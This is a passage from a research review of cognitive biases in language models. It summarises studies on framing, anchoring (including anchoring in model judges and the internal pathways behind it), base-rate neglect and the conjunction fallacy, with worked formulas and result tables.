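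In the experiment, reasoning models did mostly choose the option with the higher average payoff. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect payoff maximiser, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the leading models all moved away from maximising, and the conversational ones moved much further. But calculating averages doesn't help with Kahneman and Tversky's gambles, where the options have equal averages, so these results don't show what a reasoning model would choose there.

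Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices. In one version of the equations, σ was 0.87 for both people and GPT-5.1, which suggests the same attitude to risk. But in another version that fitted about as well, σ for people was 0.04, which is a reason not to read too much into such fits.

A study of advice provides better evidence on reasoning models. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone is considering a consequential step, such as a treatment, an investment, a course or a consumer claim. They used four chances of success for each scenario, from 20% to 80%. The gain version stated the chance of success ("60% chance of success"), and the loss version stated the chance of failure ("40% chance of not succeeding"). Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

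The answer differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63.3% of cases. The reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed theirs in about a third of cases, so reasoning before answering does not remove the effect. The other four models changed theirs in 22% to 29% of cases.

Outright reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. In most of the changed cases, the model was uncertain under the gain wording and said no under the loss wording. The next most common change was from yes to uncertain. These two shifts make up 92% of all changes, and both make the answer more discouraging under the loss wording, so this is a bias and not noise. Zhang and colleagues also measured the noise directly by running three of the models repeatedly on more conversational versions of the prompts. Two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of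 the time, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time.

Patients don't usually state a probability when they ask about a treatment. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Each prompt included the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed. Answers to oppositely worded questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive question.

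The difference of about 4 points is statistically significant and went the same way in all eight models, but it is small compared with the disagreement that occurs when the wording stays the same. The effect was larger in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing the same view. Yun and colleagues show that wording matters even when the evidence is fixed. An agreement rate doesn't indicate which way the answers moved, so it can't establish that the models lean towards whatever the question suggests.

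### When the wording carries information

Two descriptions of the same fact can give a listener different information, because speakers choose their words for a reason. Dentella and colleagues argue that a physician may describe a treatment positively or negatively depending on the alternatives, in which case a patient who responds to the frame may be adapting sensibly to the context.

Preferring a treatment described as having "90% survival" can be correct reasoning if the doctor's choice of which rate to quote is informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors quote the survival rate 80% of the time when a treatment is better than the alternatives and 40% of the time when it is not. By Bayes' theorem, a patient who starts with even odds should raise the probability that the treatment is better to 67% on hearing the survival rate, and lower it to 25% on hearing the mortality rate.

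A language model may have learned such regularities from its training text, and they could be useful in real conversations. A user who mentions only the chance of failure may be more worried about failing, and good advice might take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation may be justified when the user's preferences are unknown. In their experiment, a template produced both wordings, so the choice of words gave no evidence of a user's preferences, but the models had no way to detect this.

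An incomplete description causes a similar problem. "200 people are saved for certain" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader who takes it to mean at least 200 has a good reason to prefer that programme, but loses that reason on reading that 400 will die. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that their two outbreak versions may not read as equivalent. This matters for their results because the outbreak scenario accounted for almost all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o once those models could read the cards.

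Some studies of "framing" change the facts as well as the wording. *FramingQA* (2026) tests questions that contain a false presupposition. A model that goes along with one has accepted a false claim, which is a fault but not a failure of invariance. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues more broadly that work on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion and with differences of fact. Some of the question pairs used by Yun and colleagues are open to this criticism. In one pair, the user's doctor says either that the treatment will work or that it won't, and a doctor's opinion is evidence. The criticism has less force here because the model was asked to base its answer on the trial summaries, and a doctor's opinion cannot change what the trials found.

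The objection mostly doesn't apply to Kahneman and Tversky's gambles. Each problem states the starting sum and every payoff with its probability, so the reader has nothing to fill in, and no doctor or adviser implies a recommendation. The human-like pattern in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro is therefore hard to explain as a sensible inference from the wording. But this clearer evidence comes from old models, while the larger recent studies use one-sided descriptions.

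Zhang and colleagues also tried stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure in every prompt. With three models and conversational prompts, this cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of noise. Instructing the model to work out both probabilities and rely on them reduced the share only to 22.8%. Stating both figures is a simple remedy, but its success doesn't show whether the original changes were errors, because it removes both the one-sided emphasis and any hint in the speaker's choice of words. A more decisive test would keep the one-sided wordings and tell the model that a coin toss had decided which one to use.

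## Anchoring on irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand. In the classic experiment, described by Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Each person watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the true percentage was higher or lower, and then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65.

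A spin of a wheel has nothing to do with the UN, so the standard here is invariance. People should give the same answer after a 10 as after a 65, even if they have no idea what the right answer is. The standard changes if the number comes from a good reference book, because someone who is unsure of the answer should then move their estimate towards that number.

How far they should move depends on how reliable the source is compared with their own knowledge. Suppose that a person's own guess and the source's figure contain independent errors, and that neither tends to be too high or too low. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the source a weight of

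*w* = *s*²(own) / (*s*²(own) + *s*²(source))

where *s* is the standard deviation of each error. If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the source's, *w* is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Someone who knows the answer has no error and should give the source no weight. A random number also deserves no weight, however ignorant the person is.

### The anchoring index

Researchers usually measure anchoring by asking the same question with a high anchor and with a low one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compares the two estimates on a logarithmic scale:

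index = ln(high-anchor estimate / low-anchor estimate) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

Suppose the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67, and a model answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one. The index is ln(110/95) / ln(150/67), which is 0.147/0.806, or about 0.18. The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the ratio between the two estimates equals the ratio between the two anchors.

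An older version of the index, from the psychologists Jacowitz and Kahneman, divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors, without taking logarithms. For the wheel experiment, this version gives 20/55, or 0.36. The two versions nearly agree when the anchors are close together but can differ when they are far apart. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and estimates of 50 and 200, the older index is 0.15 and the logarithmic one is 0.30. The logarithmic version treats every doubling the same, which suits quantities that could plausibly be ten times larger or smaller.

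The index equals the weight *w* if someone averages the logarithms of their own guess and the anchor, because their own guess cancels when we subtract one estimate from the other. The index should therefore be 0 for a random number, but could rightly be 0.8 for a reliable source. An index of 0.18 would be a bias if the anchor were random, but excessive caution if it came from a reliable source.

For this reason Jhang presents the same numbers once as the output of a random generator and once as figures from a reliable source, then subtracts the index for the random numbers from the index for the sourced ones. A difference near zero is still ambiguous, because a model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore the numbers in both cases. *AnchorBench*, a 2026 test set by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, while most studies of language models use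 only one kind.

### Factual questions

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors and gave it to eleven models. For 60 questions, they followed the wheel experiment's two steps. They might ask whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then ask how many it has. For the other 40, they put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight in kilograms. They normally ran each version of each question 100 times.

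A two-step question counted as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the older index was above 0.4. In human experiments, this index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. For the irrelevant sentences, the criteria were a significant difference from the answers without the sentence and an average change of more than 20%. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

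| Model | Mean index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-sentence questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
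| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% | 22% |

The total for Qwen2.5 0.5B is so close to its higher component because many of the two-step questions were not counted, as the model gave too few usable answers to them.

Larger models were generally less affected, and the two reasoning models had the lowest totals. But the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o was only about two questions in a hundred, and GPT-4o did slightly better on the irrelevant sentences. Because of the cost, Qwen3 answered the two-step questions only 30 times per version, so a real difference on those questions was less likely to reach significance.

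The measure for the irrelevant sentences also ignores direction. A model that answers 8 kilograms on one run and 12 on the next shows a large average change even without an anchor. The significance test helps rule out pure noise, but neither the measure nor the test requires the answer to have moved towards the number. Mentioning a slot machine could also affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the number, and the study had no control sentence that mentioned one without a number. The scores of the small, erratic models therefore probably overstate how strongly they anchor.

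Anchors affect a model much less when it already knows about the quantity it is estimating. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on real general-knowledge quantities and on invented ones, such as figures for made-up commodities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for the real quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented ones. Telling the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring did not change this pattern, although the same kind of statement made it far more likely to conform to a wrong majority.

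Bose points out that copying the anchor may be rational when it is the only information available. In the formula, the model's own error is very large for a commodity that doesn't exist, so even a slightly relevant number should get nearly all the weight. Copying a number that the prompt described as random would still be a bias. The result mainly shows that one model can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on which questions the researcher picks.

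### Prices and scores

Anchors in practical tasks are rarely random numbers. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations between models and instructed the sellers to use anchoring as a tactic. The tactic worked on the models as it does on people, though less well on reasoning models. The researchers found no significant correlation between a model's susceptibility to anchoring and the personality traits they examined.

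It is hard to say how much of this effect was an error, because a seller's opening price may be evidence of what the seller would accept. A buyer who ignored it completely could lose the deal. The buyer errs only by giving the price more weight than it deserves as evidence, and judging that requires a standard for how informative an opening price is.

In another pricing test, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13.1% for GPT-4o and 5.7% for GPT-4.5. The remaining models gave the same answer every time, whatever the anchor. They showed no anchoring on those prompts, but they might show it with a different product.

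Developers also use language models as judges to score essays, answers or the work of other models. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared the scores eight models gave with and without metadata from an earlier evaluation. The metadata lowered the scores given by seven of the models by a statistically reliable amount. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell the most in points, by 0.706. Measured in standard deviations, the largest drops were 0.71 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.67 for GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.3 70B's scores fell by only 0.09.

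These figures reflect the combined effect of everything in the metadata. A version that only framed the task as a revision usually had a smaller effect than the full metadata, but the two versions differ in more than the earlier score, so the experiment can't isolate the score's effect.

An earlier score is also evidence of quality, so a judge could be right to use it. But developers usually ask for a second score because they want an independent one. Suppose the second judge gives a score halfway between the first score and the one it would have given on its own. If the developer averages the two judges' scores, the first score gets 75% of the weight and the second judge's independent score gets only 25%. This makes the average less useful, even though the second judge may have reasoned well about the essay's quality.

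### Whether stronger models anchor less

Studies disagree about whether more capable models anchor less. Huang, Bie and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues also found less in reasoning models. Lou and Sun compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and found that anchoring persisted in the stronger models even when the prompt asked them to reason step by step or ignore the hint. In the test of judges, model size predicted anchoring poorly, and one of the smallest models showed effects similar to those of GPT-4.1.

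The studies probably disagree partly because they used different anchors. Lou and Sun's hints included facts and expert opinions, which a capable reader has some reason to use. A stronger model might use an expert's figure but ignore a slot machine's, and so look more anchored in one study and less in the other. Among recent models, Jhang found only small average anchoring indices for random numbers in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with about 0.95 in the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

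Stronger models probably also do better because they remember more facts. Bose's results suggest that remembering a fact can remove the effect entirely, so it is difficult to attribute the improvement to reasoning. Huang, Bie and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers the models did not already know, but a model that has not memorised a pelican's weight can still use other knowledge to narrow it down. Strong models did no better when scoring essays, perhaps because that task has no fact to remember.

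The evidence that reasoning itself reduces anchoring comes mostly from comparisons between different models, which also differ in size and training data. A better test would run a single model with its reasoning switched on and off. Huang, Bie and colleagues examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote out and found that it mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchor had little effect. They infer that other information dilutes the anchor's effect as the model reasons. It could also be that the model mentions the anchor more often on some questions because it has little other relevant information.

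Good evidence suggests that stronger models anchor less on random numbers in factual questions. For judging and other tasks without a known answer, there is less evidence, and it is mixed.

### Output probabilities and parts of the prompt

An anchor can change the probabilities a model assigns to answers without changing which answer is most likely. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured this in six small, old models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, using prompts modelled on the wheel experiment. He calculated the probability of each answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the 101 probabilities to add up to one, and used them to calculate a weighted average of the answers.

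Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 usually raised this average, as did other increases of 55 points. With the original pair, the typical rise across the six models was 7.2 percentage points, compared with 20 in the human experiment. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from one question and the models' figure from five others. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question about African countries out of the totals because it could have been in the models' training data.

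He also tried to attribute the effect to parts of the prompt. He split each prompt into a scene, a comparison, a request for an estimate, and the anchor number. For each of the eight ways to include or omit the first three parts, he measured how much adding the number changed the log-probability of an answer, and he averaged the changes. This average is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring voting power.

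The attributions often did not match the behaviour. In GPT-Neo 125M, the higher anchor usually raised the estimate but had a lower Banzhaf value. This can happen because the comparison averages the values over all 101 answers. If an anchor makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely, the changes largely cancel. The average mostly reflects whether the number makes percentages in general more likely, not whether it raises the estimate.

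### Anchoring pathways

Activation patching tests which internal activations affect a model's answer. Researchers run the model normally, run it again on a corrupted input, and then repeat the corrupted run while restoring the original activations in one place. If the original answer returns, the activations in that place affect the answer. Huang, Bie and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B, using ten questions on which it had shown anchoring.

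The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer mainly through the model's early layers, the first stages of its processing. They affected it no more than the words naming the subject of the question did. The model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", had hardly any effect. Huang, Bie and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it arises while the model is still combining neighbouring words and doesn't greatly alter the later stages.

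Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each before and after instruction tuning, on 100 questions. They turned each question into a choice between nine numbers, including the right answer and two anchors. One question, for example, had a right answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor. The control prompt replaced the number in that sentence with a row of Xs, so any difference in results came from the number itself.

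All four models' answers moved towards the anchors. The effect was largest in the instruction-tuned Qwen, whose average answer rose by 20% of the range between the anchors after a high anchor and fell by 14% after a low one. On a range of 15 to 49 days, a 20% rise would be about 7 days. Measured anchoring also depended on the number of answer options. The instruction-tuned Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two options.

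To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues used the difference between two of the model's raw scores:

*m* = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

The software converts such scores into probabilities. If there were only these two options, the correct one would have a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−*m*). A negative change in *m* means that the anchor option has become more likely relative to the correct one.

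This formula helps explain why confidence matters as well as knowledge. Suppose an anchor lowers *m* by 2. If *m* was 6, the probability of the correct option falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. If *m* was 0.5, it falls from 62% to 18%, even though the model would have chosen the right answer without the anchor. For the same reason, an anchor has little effect on a wrong answer that the model strongly favours.

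In an earlier behavioural study, which Owusu and colleagues summarise, Owusu and Feldman found that models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A low anchoring index therefore does not guarantee that a model knows the answer, and a model that is accurate without anchors may still be swayed by an irrelevant number in the prompt.

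Owusu and colleagues then treated each model as a network of components and estimated how much each component, and each connection between components, contributed to the change in *m*. To check the estimates, they kept the highest-ranked parts (the "circuit") as they were in the control run and replaced everything else with its state from the anchored run. If the circuit carries the effect, *m* should return to its control value. They summarised the results for circuits of different sizes in a score that approaches 1 when a small circuit is enough to restore *m*. The best connection-based method scored 0.92 to 0.97, and the best component-based method scored 0.60 to 0.71. Anchoring seems to depend on how information moves between components, so a search for a few "biased" components would miss much of it.

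The models processed high and low anchors through similar pathways. Among the top 5% of connections, about two thirds were the same for both, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. The important connections started mainly in the early layers in Llama, which agrees with the patching results, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. The conclusion that anchoring is shallow may therefore hold for Llama but not for language models in general.

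Instruction tuning left the pathways in roughly the same layers but changed which connections mattered most. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the untuned Qwen recovered 92% of the change in *m*. The figure was 29% when Owusu and colleagues chose the connections using the tuned version instead. An engineer who suppressed anchoring by altering particular connections would have to recheck the fix after further training. The study covered only multiple-choice questions, and a model that writes its own number may use other pathways.

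### Remedies

Huang, Bie and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the percentage of SynAnchors questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Asking the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supplying background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Giving the model a second turn to improve its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
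| Fine-tuning on conversations without the bias | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrasting the last layer's predictions with a lower layer's | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Contrasting them with a higher early layer's | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Making the model set out a standard before it answers | 24.7% | 40.8% |

With at most 100 questions, a change of two or three points is negligible. The only large improvement came from the last remedy, in which the model first states how it will approach the question and then answers on that basis. On the two-step questions, it reduced the anchored share from 38% to 19% in Llama and from 43% to 34% in Qwen. On the questions with irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen. The average change in the answers to those questions fell slightly in Llama, from 27% to 25%, but rose in Qwen, from 23% to 32%. These mixed results are hard to interpret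 because the measure is weak for those questions.

Lou and Sun had similarly poor results when they asked the model to reason step by step, reflect, or ignore the hint. They recommend collecting hints from many angles so that no single one dominates. This works if the hints err in both directions. Anchors of 67 and 150 roughly cancel when the true value is 100, but both pull the estimate down when it is 300, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which case applies. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, which reduced the index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b.

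When a number is irrelevant, or a developer wants an independent judgment, leaving the number out of the prompt is safer than asking the model to disregard it. A developer can easily hide an earlier score from a model acting as a judge, but a model negotiating as a buyer has to know the seller's price, so it needs a sound way to decide how much weight to give that price as evidence.

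## Probability: base rates and the conjunction fallacy

Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it (the hit rate) and for 10% of those who don't (the false-positive rate). If a randomly chosen person tests positive, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that they have the disease:

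(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 = 8.33%

The figure is low because healthy people far outnumber those with the disease. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, but so do 990 of the 9,900 without it.

Someone who neglects the base rate can reach 90% by making either of two mistakes. The first is to confuse the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result. The second is to weigh the evidence correctly but start from even odds. A positive result is nine times as likely in someone with the disease, which turns even odds into 9 to 1, or 90%. Because both mistakes give the same answer, a researcher who uses only these figures can't tell which one was made. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the first mistake gives 80% and the second 94%, while the right answer is 13.91%.

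The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. This breaks the rule that P(A and B) ≤ P(B), which holds because every case in which A and B are both true is also a case in which B is true. The best-known test is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. Most people choose the second, which is an error whatever the facts about Linda are.

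### Early results on famous problems

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, 12 well-known psychology problems. It answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. It committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem. The cab problem asks for the probable colour of a cab involved in an accident. People tend to ignore how many cabs of each colour the city has, but GPT-3 gave roughly the right answer. These were single answers at temperature zero, so they can't show whether an error recurs.

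*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) asked seven models 12 questions, ten times each. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten on the Linda problem and on two versions of the AIDS task, which concerns the probability of infection after a positive test. The easier version presents the problem in a way that helps people solve it.

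| Model | Linda problem | AIDS task, original | AIDS task, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Bard (Google) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same model often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. Across all 12 questions, most wrong answers differed from the usual human ones. They came from faulty arithmetic or logic, and sometimes a model reasoned correctly but then stated a different answer. Human-like errors were most common in GPT-3.5, where they made up only 21.7% of answers. Llama 2 70B's zeros are partly due to refusals, since it gave no answer in 41.7% of its runs.

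The Linda problem is an exception to this pattern. The scores imply that at least seven of Claude 2's eight wrong answers, and at least six of GPT-3.5's nine, were instances of the conjunction fallacy. The overall figures are therefore good evidence that these models made many errors unlike human ones, but not that they were free of this bias.

### Memorised answers and surface words

Famous problems are poor tests because a model's training text probably contains them, along with discussions of the answers. A model could repeat the correct answer without being able to work it out. It could also repeat the human error, which the same discussions describe.

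In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch. Switching is better, though most people think it makes no difference. Six of the seven models in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study got this right in all ten runs. One of the six, Llama 2 13B, gave sound reasoning in only four runs and named the puzzle in nine. Its score fell to six on a version designed to be easier. Its correct answers on the original are better explained by memory of the puzzle than by skill at probability.

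Whether a model names a puzzle is only a partial check. Bard named the Linda problem and answered it correctly every time, but Claude 2 solved the Monty Hall problem every time without naming it.

A better check is to alter the problem. Binz and Schulz told GPT-3 that 15% of the city's cabs were blue and 85% green, as in the original cab problem, but asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20%, which makes its good answer to the original question much less impressive.

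Models may also react to particular words. Jhang cites an experiment by Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), who replaced the trigger words in a modified Linda problem with meaningless strings. The models then broke the conjunction rule less often. But a word like "feminist" also makes the second option fit Linda's description, and people are thought to commit the fallacy because of that fit. Replacing the word removes the fit, so the result doesn't show whether a model was matching words or making the human mistake. A more informative test would use new characters whose descriptions fit the extra detail equally well. If the errors disappeared, the original words probably caused them.

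### Base rates in tables and stories

Jhang used new scenarios and preregistered the main study by publishing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting data in October and November 2026. Preregistration prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort.

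The base-rate experiment had 20 scenarios, each with the two pairs of test accuracies given above and with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. For the 90% and 10% test, the right answers are 8.33%, 50% and 79.41%. Someone who ignores the base rate gives the same answer for all three base rates.

Jhang measured this with a slope. In logarithms, Bayes' theorem becomes a sum:

ln(odds after the evidence) = ln(odds before) + ln(hit rate / false-positive rate)

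If we plot the log odds of the correct answers against the log odds of the base rates, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. Ignoring the base rate completely gives a slope of 0, and a slope of 0.5 means that the base rate has half the influence it should. Weighing the test result incorrectly moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so Jhang also reported the average error.

All six slopes were between 1.000 and 1.002, and no average error exceeded 0.03 percentage points. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model answering without reasoning, was almost perfect. Jhang dropped the base-rate hypotheses from the confirmatory tests because the models did so well in a trial run, so these results are descriptive. Still, they suggest little, if any, base-rate neglect on problems of this kind.

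However, the problems presented the figures in a table. In an exploratory follow-up, Jhang put the figures into eight prose stories and tested a different group of models, all but one of them without reasoning. The table below gives the average error across five response scales when a model gave a single estimate.

| Model | Average error on stories, in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0.07 |
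| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 |

On the ordinary percentage scale, Qwen3-8B missed by 37 points on the stories and 0.02 on the tables. Across all response formats, 44% of its story answers on that scale matched one of the three percentages in the story. Repeating the hit rate would be one form of base-rate neglect and repeating the base rate would be the opposite error, but the 44% figure includes both kinds of match. Jhang also warns that a match doesn't prove the model copied the number.

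A model that can apply Bayes' theorem to a table can therefore still fail to find and combine the same kinds of figures in prose. Reasoning before answering may close the gap, as it seems to have done for gpt-oss-120b, but this evidence comes from one model on eight stories. Jhang did not test GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the stories.

### Natural frequencies

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people handle base rates much better when they see natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single population. For the disease test, these would be "100 of 10,000 people have the disease; 90 of them test positive; so do 990 of the other 9,900". The answer is then

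90 / (90 + 990) = 8.33%

The base rate is already built into the 90 and the 990, so the reader does not have to multiply by it. This works only if the counts come from one population. "90 of 100 people with the disease and 10 of 100 people without it" also gives frequencies, but it leaves out how many people have the disease.

If Gigerenzer is right, someone who gets a percentage problem wrong may realize that the base rate matters but not know how to combine it with the other figures.

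The same could be true of a model, so a test should present the same problem in both formats. A model that fails only with percentages has trouble with the format or the calculation, while one that fails with both may have a more general problem with base rates. If its answers differ between formats, that is also a failure of invariance, since the facts are identical. But natural frequencies require fewer calculations, so better answers with them don't show that the format itself is easier for the model to use.

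Jhang tested both formats, but the models were already so accurate with percentages that natural frequencies could not help. The older models had more room to improve, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all did better on the easier version of the AIDS task, which draws on this research. Bard's score fell by one, but the number of answers it got right for sound reasons rose from two out of ten to four out of ten. The three Llama models failed both versions every time.

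### Whether probabilities fit together

The conjunction rule is one of many ways in which probabilities have to agree with each other. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested several of them using 24 pairs of events, such as a day being cold and being rainy. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about each event and combination separately, and then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. One example is

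P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The results were not zero, and they followed a pattern also found in people. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were near zero. Sums with one extra plus term, like this one, were too high, and sums with two extra plus terms were further off. Larger models did better, but none was fully consistent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models' answers behave as if they combined a few imagined samples with a prior belief centred on 50%. In this account, if the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

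(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β)

where *N* is the number of samples and β is the strength of the prior. Take *N* = 10 and β = 1, and suppose the underlying probabilities are 30% for A, 20% for B but not A, and 50% for either. These are consistent, but the answers become 33.3%, 25% and 50%, and the sum is 8.3 points too high. Each answer has β/(*N* + 2β) added to it, and an extra plus term leaves one of these amounts uncancelled. But a model that answered 50% to every question would produce the same pattern, so the sums alone are weak evidence for the sampling explanation.

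A pull towards 50% can't by itself cause the conjunction fallacy if it is equally strong for every question, because it leaves the order of the probabilities unchanged. Random noise can cause it, though. Suppose a model's answers average 10% for B and 8% for the conjunction of A and B, which is consistent. If the answers have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the conjunction will get the higher number about 39% of the time.

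In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's, according to Jhang. GPT-5 was clearly more consistent, but violation rates alone don't show how much of the difference comes from less bias and how much from less noise.

Jhang reduced this problem by averaging the signed difference P(A and B) − P(B), so that random errors tend to cancel. The test used 20 new character sketches. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide, and the model estimates the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model either answered each question in a separate conversation or gave all the probabilities together. A positive number in the table indicates a conjunction fallacy on average.

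| Model | Asked separately, in points | Asked together, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | −2.8 |

The first four rows show no fallacy on average, though individual sketches could still have produced one. The gap between the two columns in those rows is only 2 to 3 points, but the preregistered tests confirmed its direction each time. Asking for the probabilities together both makes the rule easier to notice and lets the model see its earlier answers, so the experiment can't separate these two causes.

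The last two models did commit the fallacy when asked the questions separately, even though both had handled base rates almost perfectly and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model. These results are descriptive, but the 95% intervals exclude zero. A base-rate table specifies the calculation, whereas a character sketch requires the model to come up with its own probabilities, and a separate question contains no reminder to keep them consistent.

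Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found a similar contrast in seven current models by testing whether their answers obey the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 60% chance of being careful, and its report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. The report should then have a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% chance of being true. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and measured the gap in log odds between the model's direct answer and the one calculated from its other answers. A direct answer of 80% would give a gap of ln(80/20) − ln(74/26), or 0.34.

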